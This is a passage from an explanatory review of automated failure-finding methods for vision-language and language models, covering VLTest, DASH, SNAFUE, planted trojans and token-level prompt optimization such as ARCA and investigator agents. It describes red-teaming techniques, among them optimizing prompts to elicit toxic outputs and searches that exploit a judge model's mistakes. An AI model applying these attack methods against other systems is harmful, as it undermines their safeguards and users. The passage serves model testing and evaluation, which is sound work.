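Without those two terms, the questioner collapsed into a few templates, such as questions beginning "How many". The tested model got 66.7% of the questioner's valid questions wrong, compared with 47.6% under the full reward, so choosing by failure rate alone would have meant picking the worse search. The failure rate was 32.2% with the untrained questioner and 39.9% with ConMe, an earlier method that relies on prompting. The 126 failures against 109 in the paper's conclusion are counts of the skills that the questions tested, such as reading a logo or detecting damage,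 and not of wrong answers.

Those rates are for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model. Against the stronger Qwen3-VL-8B, the trained questioner's rate dropped to 29.4%, and a larger questioner raised it to 39.0%. Even 8 billion parameters is small by late 2026, so the rates are weak evidence about the best current models, but they still show that a stronger model needs a stronger questioner.

Training against a verifier is risky because a question also earns a reward when the verifier wrongly marks a good answer as an error. The main comparison therefore used a different VLM, Gemini 3 Flash, to score the final questions. People agreed with 80% of Gemini's verdicts about validity and 75% of its verdicts about failures. The paper reports that its human study supports the gains, but the disagreement over a quarter of the failure verdicts makes the eight-point lead over ConMe less certain.

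The questions also become more convoluted as training continues. One, for example, is about the traffic light immediately to the left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. A wrong answer is a real failure of spatial reasoning, but few users would ask such a question.

### When the right answer changes

The photographs in that method are real and unaltered, so the verifier only has to judge a question and an answer. Once a search alters the image, someone also has to check what the image now shows. Riccio and Tonella call an image valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A valid image doesn't have to be realistic. A crudely edited picture of a dog may look absurd and still be valid, because people can see that it is a dog.

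Changing an image can also change its correct label while leaving the image valid. Suppose a search starts from a handwritten 5 and adjusts it until the classifier outputs "6". If the result looks like a 6 to everyone, the image is valid and the classifier is right. Most tools of this kind keep the original label after small changes without checking that it is still correct.

Riccio and Tonella checked five tools. Each tool started from the digit 5 and produced 100 images that a classifier of handwritten digits got wrong. The tools did the same with photographs of house numbers. For ImageNet, four tools produced 20 images each, starting from images of pizza. Two people labelled every image, and Riccio and Tonella set aside those whose validity the two disagreed on.

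Results were worst on the house numbers. There, 90% of the images from Sinvad, which searches a generator's latent space, were valid, but only 9% of those valid images still showed a 5. For DLFuzz, which adds faint noise to the pixels, 96% were valid and 50% of those still showed a 5. On handwritten digits, nearly all the images from both tools were valid, but 99% of DLFuzz's kept their label, compared with 58% of Sinvad's.

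Using a generator does not necessarily make a search more trustworthy. Faint pixel noise will not turn a clear 5 into a 6, but a generator that has learned to draw digits can do so with a small change in its latent space. If the search rewards any answer other than "5", drawing a 6 is the easiest way to get one from a good classifier. Pixel searches tend to leave the correct answer unchanged but find inputs that will rarely occur by accident, whereas generator searches find natural-looking inputs but are more likely to change the correct answer.

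Results vary a good deal with the generator and the task. In the ImageNet test, Feature Perturbations, which alters the early layers of a generator, produced 20 images that were all valid and still showed pizza. The two people judging Sinvad's 20 images agreed on only ten, and said four of those showed no real object.

Maryam and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer generators and 364 human assessors. A usable test is an image that people judged valid and that still showed the expected class. The table gives the number of usable tests among the images that made the classifier err, for searches that began with the larger amount of noise. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress and reconstruct images. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The diffusion model is Stable Diffusion.

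| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| Small photographs, ten classes | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

Stable Diffusion was the best choice for photographs and the worst for digits. Its ImageNet results may overstate how well it works, because Maryam and colleagues tuned it separately on teddy bears and on pizza. Even so, nearly half of its failing teddy bear images were unusable. Using less noise in the search sometimes helped. On house numbers, it reduced Stable Diffusion's failing images from 95 to 66 but raised the number of usable ones from 4 to 15. A tool judged by the number of errors it triggers could therefore look better while producing fewer valid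 tests.

Hiring hundreds of human assessors is expensive, so researchers have tried to automate the validity check. They usually train a VAE on the classifier's training images and reject any test image that the VAE reconstructs badly. Riccio and Tonella found that two such validators agreed with human assessors 78% of the time on average. The validators rejected nearly two thirds of the handwritten digits from one tool, mostly because the background was no longer pure black, even though people could read them. On ImageNet, they accepted every image, including Sinvad's incoherent patchworks.

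These validators detect whether an image resembles the training data. *DEEPNAQQAL* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a validator directly on people's judgments, and it was up to 14% more accurate than the best of six alternatives, which included large language models. It still predicts only whether an image is valid, not whether the image kept its original label, so a 5 that had been changed into a perfect 6 would pass.

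### How VLTest checks its failures

For a VLM the right answer depends on the image and the text together, so there are more ways to change it by accident. Repainting a wall changes the answer to "What colour is the wall?" but not to "How many people are there?" Paraphrasing a question can also change its meaning. Duan and colleagues' VLTest deals with this problem in more detail than the earlier tools.

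It edits an image by replacing the 15 most frequent codes in its 32-by-32 latent grid. For the text, one language model writes paraphrases, another swaps individual words, and the program keeps the versions closest in meaning to the original. At this stage, 86.5% of the image variants and 78.8% of the text variants still have their original answer. Automatic filters for visual and semantic similarity then remove 70% to 77% of the variants whose answer has changed, but also 9% to 16% of those whose answer is unchanged.

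Encoding and decoding an image can alter it even if none of its codes are edited. Colours shift, lettering blurs and small objects may disappear. These changes alone altered the correct answer for 2% to 6% of the images that Duan and colleagues sampled. They dropped those images, along with any on which the model no longer gave an accepted answer. The model's output still differed between the raw and reconstructed versions for 4% to 9% of the images they kept. A tester who compared edited images with the raw photographs would wrongly attribute some of these differences to the edits. VLTest avoids this by using the reconstructed image as its starting point throughout.

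When a model fails on an edited image with a rewritten text, VLTest compares four inputs:

- the reconstructed image with the original text
- the edited image with the original text
- the reconstructed image with the rewritten text
- the edited image with the rewritten text

It attributes an error to the combination of changes only if the right answer is the same for all four image-question pairs and the model errs only on the pair with both changes. In one example, a model correctly said that some donuts were brown when only their shading or only the wording of the question had changed, but said they were yellow when both had changed.

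The oracle comes from a different model family than the tested models. It judges whether the original answer still holds before it receives the tested model's output, so that output cannot affect the judgment.

VLTest confirmed 81.7% of its 148,314 candidates this way. In most of the rejected cases, 14.8% of all candidates, the right answer had changed. Counting every change in the model's answer as a failure would have inflated the total by about 22%. Agreement with human labels ranged from 88.8% to 94.6%, but the samples were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the lowest figure is about 75% to 97%.

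The oracle rejected 22.5% of the candidates in which both the image and the text had changed. Checking the doubly edited input by itself accounted for 19.7 percentage points. In many of these cases, each edit was harmless alone but the two together changed the right answer, so checking the edits one at a time would have missed the problem. Checking the inputs with a single edit accounted for the other 2.8 points. This share is low because VLTest tests the single edits first and prioritizes combining those the model handled correctly. Most of the screening by single edits therefore happened before the oracle ran.

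"Caused by the combination" can still mean two things. The edits may interact, or each may push the model part of the way towards a wrong answer. Duan and colleagues separate these cases with the model's scores. Let η be the margin by which the model prefers the right answer to the wrong one it eventually gives. If the two effects simply add up, the margin after both edits should be

η(both) = η(image edit) + η(text edit) − η(no edit)

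Suppose the margin is 2.0 with no edit, 0.8 after the image edit and 0.9 after the text edit. Subtracting both drops from 2.0 gives −0.3, so the edits' separate effects are enough to explain the failure. If the margins after the single edits were 1.5 and 1.4, the same calculation would give 0.9, and a failure would point to an interaction between the edits. Only 16.5% of the failures that Duan and colleagues could analyse this way were interactions, and the separate effects were enough to explain the rest.

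VLTest also found failures in general-purpose models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B, where 112 to 250 of every 1,000 inputs with two edits produced a confirmed failure of the combination. Those models are no longer near the frontier. These figures depend on how extensively VLTest searches, so they are not failure rates for the models. In the main experiment, on smaller task-specific models, VLTest tried up to 1,000 combinations per starting image and found at least one failure for 98.2% of the images.

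VLTest does not produce a description like "on a flower". Two of the researchers sorted 180 of the failures by hand. The largest group, with 52, involved matching an attribute or a name to the right object, and another 46 involved spatial or other relations. Those categories are too broad to serve as the *d* in the definition of a systematic failure, and Duan and colleagues did not measure how often the models fail on new, unedited inputs of either kind.

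## Can a synthesized image lead to failures on real ones?

When a model fails on a synthesized image, the image may not be a valid test, and nothing like it may exist outside the generator. A tester can avoid both problems by using the image only as a query for a program that retrieves similar real photographs and runs the model on them. DASH (2025) does this for VLMs, and SNAFUE (2022) did it for an image classifier, using small patches pasted into photographs.

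### How DASH searches

DASH looks for object hallucinations, in which a VLM reports an object that is not in the picture. If the object is a dam, the search that Augustin and colleagues built goes like this:

1. The language model Llama 3.1-70B writes 50 descriptions of scenes that often go with dams but contain neither a dam nor any part of one. A reservoir among wooded hills would do.
2. Stable Diffusion XL draws each scene. The program then adjusts the generator's inputs so that the VLM becomes more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether it can see a dam, while an object detector still finds none.
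3. The program fetches the photographs in Re-LAION-5B whose CLIP embeddings lie closest to that of the finished picture. It keeps those on which the VLM answers "yes" and the detector's confidence in a dam is no higher than 0.1.
4. Each photograph it keeps becomes a new query, and the neighbours go through the same two checks.
5. The program sorts the surviving photographs into clusters of similar images.

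The program uses DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images are, rather than CLIP, both for the sorting and for removing near copies.

The optimization in step 2 minimizes the sum of two losses:

ℓ = −log *p* − log(1 − *d*)

Here *p* is the probability that the VLM answers "yes", and *d* is the detector's highest confidence that any region of the picture shows a dam (confidences below 0.05 count as zero). Suppose the first picture has *p* = 0.02 and no detection, which gives a loss of 3.9. Raising *p* to 0.9 without a detection lowers the loss to 0.1. But if the program reached 0.9 by drawing an actual dam, which the detector found with a confidence of 0.8, the loss would be 1.7. The second term is meant to stop the search from changing what the picture actually shows, as the digit generators did when they turned a 5 into a 6.

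It can't stop this completely, because the loss is just as low when the detector misses a dam as when there is no dam. The same detector checks the retrieved photographs, so it can miss the same kinds of dams there.

The program uses a version of the generator that draws a picture in a single pass, because with an ordinary diffusion model the gradient would have to run back through many passes. It makes 25 adjustments to three inputs (the random latent and two numerical encodings of the written description) and keeps the picture with the lowest loss. It moves the latent in steps a tenth as large as those for the encodings, so most of the change probably comes from the encodings. An encoding can move to a point that no sentence would produce, which lets the search reach scenes that Llama did not describe.

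The appendix gives two examples of this drift. For "bathtub", one search started from scented lotions on a shelf and ended with a person shopping for bath bombs. For "leopard", the search added beads to a picture of cracks in a rock. Augustin and colleagues then retrieved real photographs of bath bombs in which PaliGemma, a small VLM from Google, reported a bathtub, and real photographs of beads in which it reported a leopard.

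### Optimized pictures against written descriptions

A simpler version, DASH-LLM, takes less compute because it skips the generator and uses Llama's descriptions as the queries. It needs only the VLM's answers, whereas the full version, DASH-OPT, needs the VLM's gradients.

Augustin and colleagues ran DASH-LLM and DASH-OPT for 380 kinds of object on three open VLMs: PaliGemma-3B and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, one using the language model Vicuna and the other Mistral. For PaliGemma, DASH-OPT found 3,895 clusters and DASH-LLM 1,892. That is about ten clusters per object against five, so "dam", with 10 against 4, is fairly typical. Over all three models, DASH found more than 19,000 clusters containing 950,000 images, so at least 13,000 of the clusters came from the LLaVA-NeXT models.

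The number of images does not always follow the number of clusters. For "ptarmigan", a grouse-like bird, PaliGemma's clusters rose from 7 to 21 and the images in them from 613 to 5,079. For "Baumkuchen", a layered German cake, the clusters for the Mistral version of LLaVA-NeXT rose from 17 to 40, but the images only from 3,028 to 3,428. In the second case, optimization found more variety without finding many more failures. (How much more variety depends on the similarity threshold at which the program merges clusters, so the counts are best read as a comparison between the two searches.)

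The two methods also find different kinds of clusters. Llama's descriptions, used in DASH-LLM, tend to lead to confusions that a person might have guessed. PaliGemma reported a fireboat in pictures of police using water cannons, and the Vicuna version of LLaVA-NeXT reported chain mail in pictures of medieval swords. The optimized pictures, used in DASH-OPT, led to confusions that a person would be unlikely to guess. PaliGemma reported a hockey puck in pictures of stacked oranges, and one cluster consists of 111 photographs of fountain pens in which a model reported Baumkuchen, a layered cake. For all three models, Augustin and colleagues found that the failures from DASH-OPT lay further from the original descriptions than those from DASH-LLM.

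Producing this variety takes a lot of computation. Fifty queries for each of 380 objects makes 19,000 optimizations. Each takes about 50 seconds for PaliGemma on an A100, a data-centre GPU, for a total of about 264 GPU-hours, or eleven days on one GPU. The LLaVA-NeXT models take about a minute per query, which adds roughly 317 hours for each model. DASH-LLM doesn't need these optimizations. With the same 264 hours, a tester could instead have Llama write many more descriptions and retrieve photographs for all of them. We can't tell from the comparison at 50 queries each which approach would find more.

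A bigger problem is that DASH-OPT differs from DASH-LLM in two ways. It optimizes its query, and it searches with a picture instead of a sentence. Even an unoptimized picture may fetch different photographs from those fetched by the sentence used to generate it. The obvious control is to search with the generator's first picture, before any optimization, which would take little extra computation because DASH-OPT generates that picture anyway. The appendices show several of these starting pictures next to the optimized ones, but they don't report how many clusters the starting pictures lead to. So some unknown part of the increase from 1,892 to 3,895 clusters may come from searching with pictures rather than from optimizing them.

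The bath bombs and beads are evidence that optimization does contribute something. They weren't in the starting descriptions but appeared during optimization, and the model failed on real photographs of them. But these are chosen examples, so they don't show how much optimization contributes.

Some evidence also suggests that optimization is most worth the extra computation for common objects. Augustin and colleagues grouped objects by how often they occur in OpenImages, a large set of labelled photographs. Failures were easiest to find for rare objects, where both versions of DASH did well. Failures were scarcer for common objects, and DASH-OPT found many more images per object than DASH-LLM. If that pattern also holds across models, optimization should matter more as models improve and the easily guessed failures disappear. No published results appear to test this on a strong model.

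The failures DASH-OPT finds are a little more specific to the model it targets. When Augustin and colleagues tested the photographs on other VLMs, those from DASH-OPT fooled the other model slightly less often than those from DASH-LLM in 22 of 24 comparisons. This is expected, since DASH-OPT follows one model's gradients. It doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to repair that model, but someone looking for weaknesses that VLMs share might do better with DASH-LLM's descriptions, which also take much less compute.

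Part of the difference could come from photographs that really do contain the object. Every competent model will detect the object in these and be wrongly counted as fooled, and searches that stay close to an object's usual surroundings may return more such photographs. The human check described next covered only DASH-OPT's results for PaliGemma, so it can't rule this out.

### Is the object really absent?

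For that check, Augustin and colleagues looked at ten random photographs for each object. The object was visible in 5.2% of them, and another 7.8% were ambiguous, which leaves 87% as clear failures. Most of the mistakes came from a few objects. The detector did not detect vans or trucks as cars, and it missed plush mice and coloured eggs. A tester could remove much of the error by dropping or rechecking those objects.

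POPE, the usual benchmark for object hallucination, did much worse on the same check. Its questions are about whether an object appears in a photograph from COCO, a collection that people have labelled with 80 kinds of object. PaliGemma answered "yes" to 137 of the 4,500 questions whose answer in the benchmark was "no". PaliGemma was right in 35 of those 137 cases (25.5%), and another 31 (22.6%) were ambiguous, so only about half were real hallucinations.

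The 35 wrong labels are under 1% of the 4,500, but they matter a lot because PaliGemma makes so few real mistakes on these photographs. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels for the whole benchmark and found that the models' ranking changed noticeably.

With a more recent system, problems with the labels account for most of the apparent errors. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a method for deciding when a VLM can answer from a single view of an image and when it has to look more closely. By POPE's labels, 234 of its single-view answers were wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 of these were right, 41 were removed as ambiguous, and only 56 were still wrong. A benchmark with so few real errors left is nearly useless for finding failures, but a search through billions of photographs can still find many.

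The size of the corpus matters. Augustin and colleagues took photographs on which PaliGemma hallucinated, such as colourful wellington boots that it mistook for an apple and baobab trees that it mistook for a sausage. They looked for the nearest neighbours of these photographs in COCO's training set (80,000 images) and Objects365 (1.7 million). PaliGemma got all of the neighbours right in the examples they show, so someone who had mined only those two collections would have seen no sign of the problem.

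Like ImageNet-A, the clusters leave out the photographs that the model got right, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. A person also has to look at each cluster and describe it. This is easy for wellington boots but hard for some of the ptarmigan clusters, which mix surreal artwork with auroras.

The question can also be ambiguous. The Vicuna version of LLaVA-NeXT reported a beehive in many portraits of women, and Augustin and colleagues suspect that it interpreted the word as the hairstyle. If a woman in the picture does have a beehive, "yes" is a defensible answer. Many of the "ptarmigan" photographs show mountains, and several mountains are called Ptarmigan Peak. However, Augustin and colleagues looked up some of the pictured mountains and found that they had unrelated names, so "yes" was wrong in those cases.

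DASH also finds only one kind of mistake, a false "yes" to a question about a single object. Augustin and colleagues also looked for photographs in which the VLM overlooks an object that is there, but the detector was worse at confirming these mistakes, and they left this as a proof of concept. VLMs make more mistakes on longer questions than on the kind DASH asks. In *FINER*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave InternVL3.5-14B, an open VLM, questions that each contained one false detail. On one set of images, it correctly answered "no" about 80% of the time when the question named a single object, but only about 20% of the time when the question also mentioned attributes and relations, most of them true.

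### How later models do on DASH's photographs

Augustin and colleagues turned some of their results into a benchmark, DASH-B. They pooled the photographs found with all three VLMs and kept those that also fooled two stronger models, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2-Vision. Two people then confirmed that the object was absent. DASH-B has 1,341 of these photographs, covering 70 objects, and another 1,341 in which the object is present, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%.

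GPT-4o-mini scored 86.3%, the highest of the 18 models listed, but still hallucinated the object in 23% of the photographs that lacked it. On POPE, it had the lowest score of the same 18 models, 84.2%. Larger models were not reliably better. InternVL2.5 correctly answered "no" on 47% of the photographs without the object with 8 billion parameters, 57% with 26 billion, 55% with 38 billion and 50% with 78 billion.

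Xiao and colleagues tested some newer models, which scored no higher: 74.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 68.3% for InternVL3.5-8B and 55.8% for InternVL3.5-14B. The last score is barely above what a model gets by always answering "yes", and below every score in the older InternVL2.5 family. Small gaps between the two sets of results mean little, though, since Xiao and colleagues report 58.0% for a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 (another name for LLaVA-NeXT), while Augustin and colleagues report 53.7% and 61.7% for their two versions of that size.

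These small open models from 2025 are far behind the best systems of late 2026, so their scores don't carry over to those systems. The results still make it unlikely that the problem goes away with each new release. *DO-Bench* (2026) supports this with a different design. It presents several altered versions of the same scene, varying how strongly the context suggests an object and how visible the evidence is. Larger models and better vision components often improved what the VLMs could perceive, but many VLMs still followed the context when it conflicted with the picture. How often they did so varied widely between model families.

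DASH-B scores are also a poor guide to how often a model hallucinates in use, because every photograph without the object was chosen for having fooled at least three VLMs. When the benchmark goes out of date, a tester can run the search again on a new model, but without access to the model's gradients they have to settle for DASH-LLM.

### Training on the photographs

If the clusters reflect broad weaknesses, training on some of them should help with others. Augustin and colleagues held back one cluster per object and fine-tuned PaliGemma on photographs from the rest. They used 200 of these photographs for each object, plus 400 in which the object was present. The clusters contained only photographs PaliGemma had failed on, so it had gotten none of the held-back ones right before training. Afterward it got 77.7% of them right.

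A model can achieve that by answering "no" more often, and this one did so to some extent. On ordinary photographs that contained the object, its rate of correct "yes" answers fell from 81.1% to 76.0%. Nearly all the drop came from Objects365. Objects there are often small and in the background, whereas the retrieved training photographs showed them prominently.

Augustin and colleagues therefore trained a second version, replacing the retrieved photographs of Objects365's objects with images from that dataset's training set. The rate of correct "yes" answers rose to 85.1%, above its starting level, but accuracy on the held-back clusters was 57.6%. The 57.6% is the more trustworthy figure because this model improved on both "yes" and "no" answers. Its DASH-B score rose from 56.4% to 68.0%.

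Accuracy on two benchmarks of general questions about images fell only slightly in the second version, by about one percentage point or less. On AMBER, a separate hallucination benchmark, accuracy on questions about whether an object is present rose from 93.2% to 95.4%, so the training helped at least a little on photographs that DASH had not found.

This repair can't be attributed to the optimized pictures, because the training set mixed photographs from DASH-OPT and DASH-LLM. There was also no control model trained on the same number of ordinary photographs, as there was in AdaVision.

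### SNAFUE and the patches that did not match

SNAFUE's results include many matches that failed, whereas DASH's are mostly about matches that succeeded. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) tested a ResNet-18, a small ImageNet classifier that was already dated. The aim was to find ordinary things that, when pasted into a photograph of one class, make the classifier output another. For example, pasting in a picture of a cat makes it classify a photocopier as a printer.

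To find such a patch, the program first synthesizes one by adjusting numbers inside BigGAN until it produces a small picture that makes the classifier label photocopiers as printers wherever it is pasted. The program makes 30 of these patches and keeps the ten that work best. People often can't describe what such a patch shows. Even when they can, the visible content may not be what fools the classifier, since the patch could also contain a pattern that only the network responds to.

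The program then searches 265,457 real images from existing datasets for ones that affect the classifier in the same way. SNAFUE uses the activations of the classifier's second-to-last layer, from which the classifier computes its final answer, as the embedding. Two patches that produce similar activations should affect that answer similarly, even if a person sees no resemblance between them.

SNAFUE takes the 300 real images closest to any of the synthetic patches, leaving out those that the classifier associates with the target class. It pastes each image at random places into 50 photographs of the source class and keeps the ten images that most raise the classifier's confidence in the target. Testing 300 images takes 15,000 classifications for each pair of classes, compared with about 13 million for the whole pool.

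Casper and colleagues ran this for 5,000 pairs of classes that the classifier already tended to confuse, which gave 50,000 real patches. Of these, 6.9% raised the rate of the target answer by at least 50 percentage points. The best patch for each pair reached that level in 963 of the 5,000 pairs (about 19%).

As a control, they cut patches from the middle of photographs of the target class and screened them in the same proportion. Of these, 10.4% worked at least half the time. SNAFUE's patches worked about two thirds as often, but they were supposed to contain nothing from the target class, while the control patches did. Pasting a piece of a printer into a photograph of a photocopier puts part of a printer in the picture, so "printer" is hardly a mistake.

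In one case, the program got hippopotamuses classified as Indian elephants by pasting in African elephants, which the filter had missed. The comparison with target-class patches doesn't show how much of the success was due to the synthetic patches. A more useful control would screen 300 random images from the pool and keep the best ten, because screening helps a good deal by itself. The final ten improved as the program tried more real images, while changing the number of synthetic patches between 4 and 64 made little difference.

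The method mostly failed for unrelated classes. Casper and colleagues tried ten kinds of clothing as the source and ten traffic-related classes, such as fire engines and traffic lights, as the target. They chose these classes because a self-driving car that mistakes a pedestrian's coat for part of the street could kill someone. The synthetic patches usually worked on more than half of the source photographs, but only one of the 1,000 real patches did.

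Just over half of the real patches worked on at least one of the 50 photographs. That is an easy standard to meet, and the synthetic patches that the program had used as its guide were far more effective. Casper and colleagues leave open whether SNAFUE is at fault or whether ordinary objects can't reliably cause such confusions.

Even SNAFUE's successes are less natural than DASH's. Both parts of the image are real, but the program combined them, with a square picture of a cat covering about 15% of a photocopier. The result suggests that a photograph of a cat sitting on a photocopier might fool the classifier, but somebody would have to take or find one to be sure.

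### Looking for flaws that someone has planted

Nobody knows which flaws an ordinary model has, so a search that finds none is hard to interpret. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* by planting the flaws themselves. They retrained a ResNet-50 on data with some images altered or relabelled, so that it learned 12 false associations, known as trojans. For example, a smiley emoji pasted anywhere in a photograph made the model label it "bullfrog", and a fork in a photograph made the label "cicada" more likely. The style of the whole image, such as a texture like elephant skin, triggered other trojans.

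They then ran nine tools, including SNAFUE, that synthesize images to reveal what a network responds to, and showed people the output. Each person had to pick the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A hundred people saw the output of each tool, and another hundred saw the output of all nine together.

On average, no tool led people to the right answer more than half the time. SNAFUE was among the best, along with two methods that, like its own first stage, make patches by steering a generator. People who saw the results from all the tools did best, though the margin was small enough that it could be due to chance. No tool helped people identify the style trojans, possibly because most of the tools were designed to find something in one place in the picture.

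The test was in some ways easier than real debugging. Planted associations tend to be strong (the emoji worked 96% of the time, though the fork only 31%), and people chose from a list of eight candidate triggers, which a developer looking for an unknown flaw wouldn't have. The networks and tools are also old, and a current VLM would probably read the synthetic pictures better than CLIP, which did worse than people when Casper and colleagues tried it in their place. Still, in many cases people looked at pictures that the tools had made to reveal a real flaw and picked the wrong trigger, which is a reason not to trust a synthetic picture just because it seems to show something.

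### When no real image matches

If a synthetic picture fools a model but none of the retrieved photographs does, the failure may be an artefact, with the model reacting to something in the synthetic picture that cameras don't produce rather than to the visible content. This may have happened with the clothing patches. It may also explain the 30 confusions that Wiles and colleagues never saw on Google's photographs.

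If a search finds no matching photograph, the failure may be an artefact of the generator, but it is equally possible that the corpus has no suitable one. SNAFUE's pool was about 20,000 times smaller than Re-LAION-5B, so it probably lacked a good match for some synthetic patches. A tester who had searched for PaliGemma's failures on wellington boots only in COCO and Objects365 might have mistaken a real weakness for an artefact of the generator.

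The search can also miss a photograph that is in the corpus, because the embedding places it far from the query. Casper and colleagues list this as one way SNAFUE can fail, and their work with planted flaws suggests a way to test for it. Their 2022 pool included four trojan triggers, so it was certain to contain a matching image for each of those flaws, and any miss had to come from the search. A tester using DASH could do the same by adding a few photographs already known to fool the model and checking whether the search returns them.

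Searching growing portions of the corpus helps separate the other two explanations. If matches keep turning up as the corpus grows, a larger one would probably yield more. If there are still none as it grows from a million images to a billion, an artefact becomes the more likely explanation. For everyday objects, the tester can check more easily by taking photographs. Fifty pictures of colourful wellington boots can be taken in an afternoon, and if the model gets them all right, the tester can be fairly confident that the boots did not cause the failure.

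## How do mining and synthesis work on language models?

Searches for a language model's failures also use mining and synthesis, but both work differently on text. A search that optimizes text has to swap whole tokens, and GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 to choose from. Gradients still help, because the model first converts each token into an embedding. The gradient gives the direction in which moving that embedding would raise the score, but usually no token has the embedding that the move would produce. The program can therefore use the gradient only to pick candidate replacements, which it then has to test.

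Failures are also harder for an oracle to detect in text. An object detector can check whether a photograph contains a dam, but whether a reply is false, insulting or dangerous depends on its meaning. Testers with thousands of replies to judge usually use another model to judge them, and a search can exploit that model's mistakes. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) scored outputs with a neural toxicity classifier, but their search found non-toxic text that the classifier rated as toxic. So they switched to a cruder score that adds up how toxic each token is by itself.

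Mining uses recorded conversations, in which the user's prompts are real but the replies came from whichever model was running at the time, often one that is now obsolete. To learn whether a current model fails, the tester has to send it the old prompt again, as deployment simulation does. This works cleanly for only one reply, because the user's next message was a response to the old model.

### Optimizing a prompt token by token

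Jones and colleagues search for a prompt *x* and an output *o* together. A score φ(*x*, *o*) expresses the failure they are looking for, for example that the prompt is in French and the output in English. The output must also be what the model really produces when it picks the most likely token at each step. That condition is all or nothing, so it gives the search no gradient to follow. They maximize this instead:

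φ(*x*, *o*) + λ log *p*(*o* | *x*)

Here *p*(*o* | *x*) is the probability the model gives the output after the prompt, and λ sets its weight. If this probability is above one half, the condition holds. The output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each token's probability must also exceed one half, which makes that token the model's first choice. In practice, a much lower probability was often enough.

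Their algorithm, ARCA, works like this:

1. The program fills the prompt and the output with random tokens and picks one position.
2. It estimates the score for every token in the vocabulary at that position. A single run of the model gives the exact probability of each token given the text before it. Gradients supply a rough estimate of the rest. The program averages them over several random tokens, because a gradient taken at one token is a poor guide to distant ones.
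3. It computes the exact score for the most promising candidates and keeps the best.
4. It moves to the next position and continues until the model really produces the output and the score is high enough, or until it reaches a limit.

Without the estimates, updating a single position would take about 50,000 runs of the model.

One test was to find prompts that made GPT-2 name each of the 100 US senators. ARCA succeeded in 72% of attempts, compared with 58% for AutoPrompt, an earlier method that uses a rougher estimate. Some prompts exposed factual errors. Given "Oklahoma Senator", GPT-2 named John Cornyn, a senator for Texas.

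A user might well type that, but many of ARCA's prompts are gibberish. The French ones were often just French words in no grammatical order. Jones and colleagues used two remedies. They fixed the opening words of the prompt, such as "She said", and they added a term to the score that rewards prompts the model itself considers likely:

(1/(*m* − 1)) Σᵢ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

To make prompts more natural, ARCA can add a term to its objective, the average log probability of the prompt's tokens after the first, each given the tokens before it. The resulting prompts still read like fragments, partly because GPT-2's probabilities are a poor measure of fluency. Prompts that ARCA found for GPT-J, a larger model, were more natural even without the extra term.

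Both models are long obsolete, and some of the failures were specific to them. Of 100 prompts that made GPT-2 produce toxic text, 20 also did so with GPT-3. An unsuccessful search is also hard to interpret. Every method failed more often than it succeeded on toxic outputs three tokens long, but some of those outputs may have no prompt that produces them.

### What optimized prompts contain

People rarely type gibberish by accident, so how useful a gibberish prompt is to a tester depends on what the model is reacting to. Two studies examined this with harmless prompts. They recorded how a model continued ordinary text, then optimized a second prompt, called an "evil twin", to get the same or a similar continuation. For "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass", one twin began "Bee Squeak Dickie paw". Both studies used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a common optimizer that ranks replacement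 tokens by gradient, then tests the best ones exactly.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, analyzed 208 ten-token prompts they had optimized for Pythia-6.9B, an open model. About 20% of the tokens had no effect and could be removed. They were probably there only because the optimizer had to fill ten positions. The last token mattered most, since replacing it almost always ruined the continuation. It usually led into the continuation as naturally as a token in ordinary text would.

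The remaining tokens were either fillers or keywords. Fillers could be replaced by many unrelated tokens but not removed. Keywords had few substitutes, and those tended to be close in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Changing a token sometimes had a predictable effect. For example, replacing "mushrooms" with "face" in one prompt made the model describe the colour of a face instead of a mushroom.

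Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) found in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* that optimized prompts also use rarer tokens than ordinary text does. They studied 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters and a small model they trained on children's stories. In both optimized and natural prompts, the most influential token was most often punctuation, usually at the end, and the other tokens were most often nouns.

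However, a simple classifier that read only a few of the model's activations could tell the two kinds of prompt apart with high accuracy. Melamed and colleagues suggest that a provider could use this to spot attacks. It also gives testers a reason for caution, because a failure on an optimized prompt may depend on processing that ordinary text never triggers. The evidence for this is mixed, though. When the researchers switched off the activations that best separated the two kinds, this mostly did no more harm to the optimized prompts than to the natural ones.

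These findings suggest a check like the one DASH makes with photographs, in which a tester would strip out the useless tokens, put the keywords into an ordinary sentence and see whether the model still fails. Neither study included this check, and because both started from harmless text, their results can't show how often it would work.

### Training a model to write the prompts

A pretrained language model already writes fluently, so using one as the generator avoids most gibberish. In 2022, Perez and colleagues fine-tuned one model to write prompts that led another to produce toxic text, and used a classifier as the oracle.

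Investigator agents are a later version in which the tester specifies the behaviour to look for. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained theirs against Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model:

1. They send the target model many existing prompts and save its responses.
2. They fine-tune the investigator on these pairs in reverse, so that it learns to guess the prompt from the response.
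3. They give it a response they want, let it propose several prompts, and train it to prefer those that make the response more likely.
4. They repeat the third step, penalizing prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would have written.

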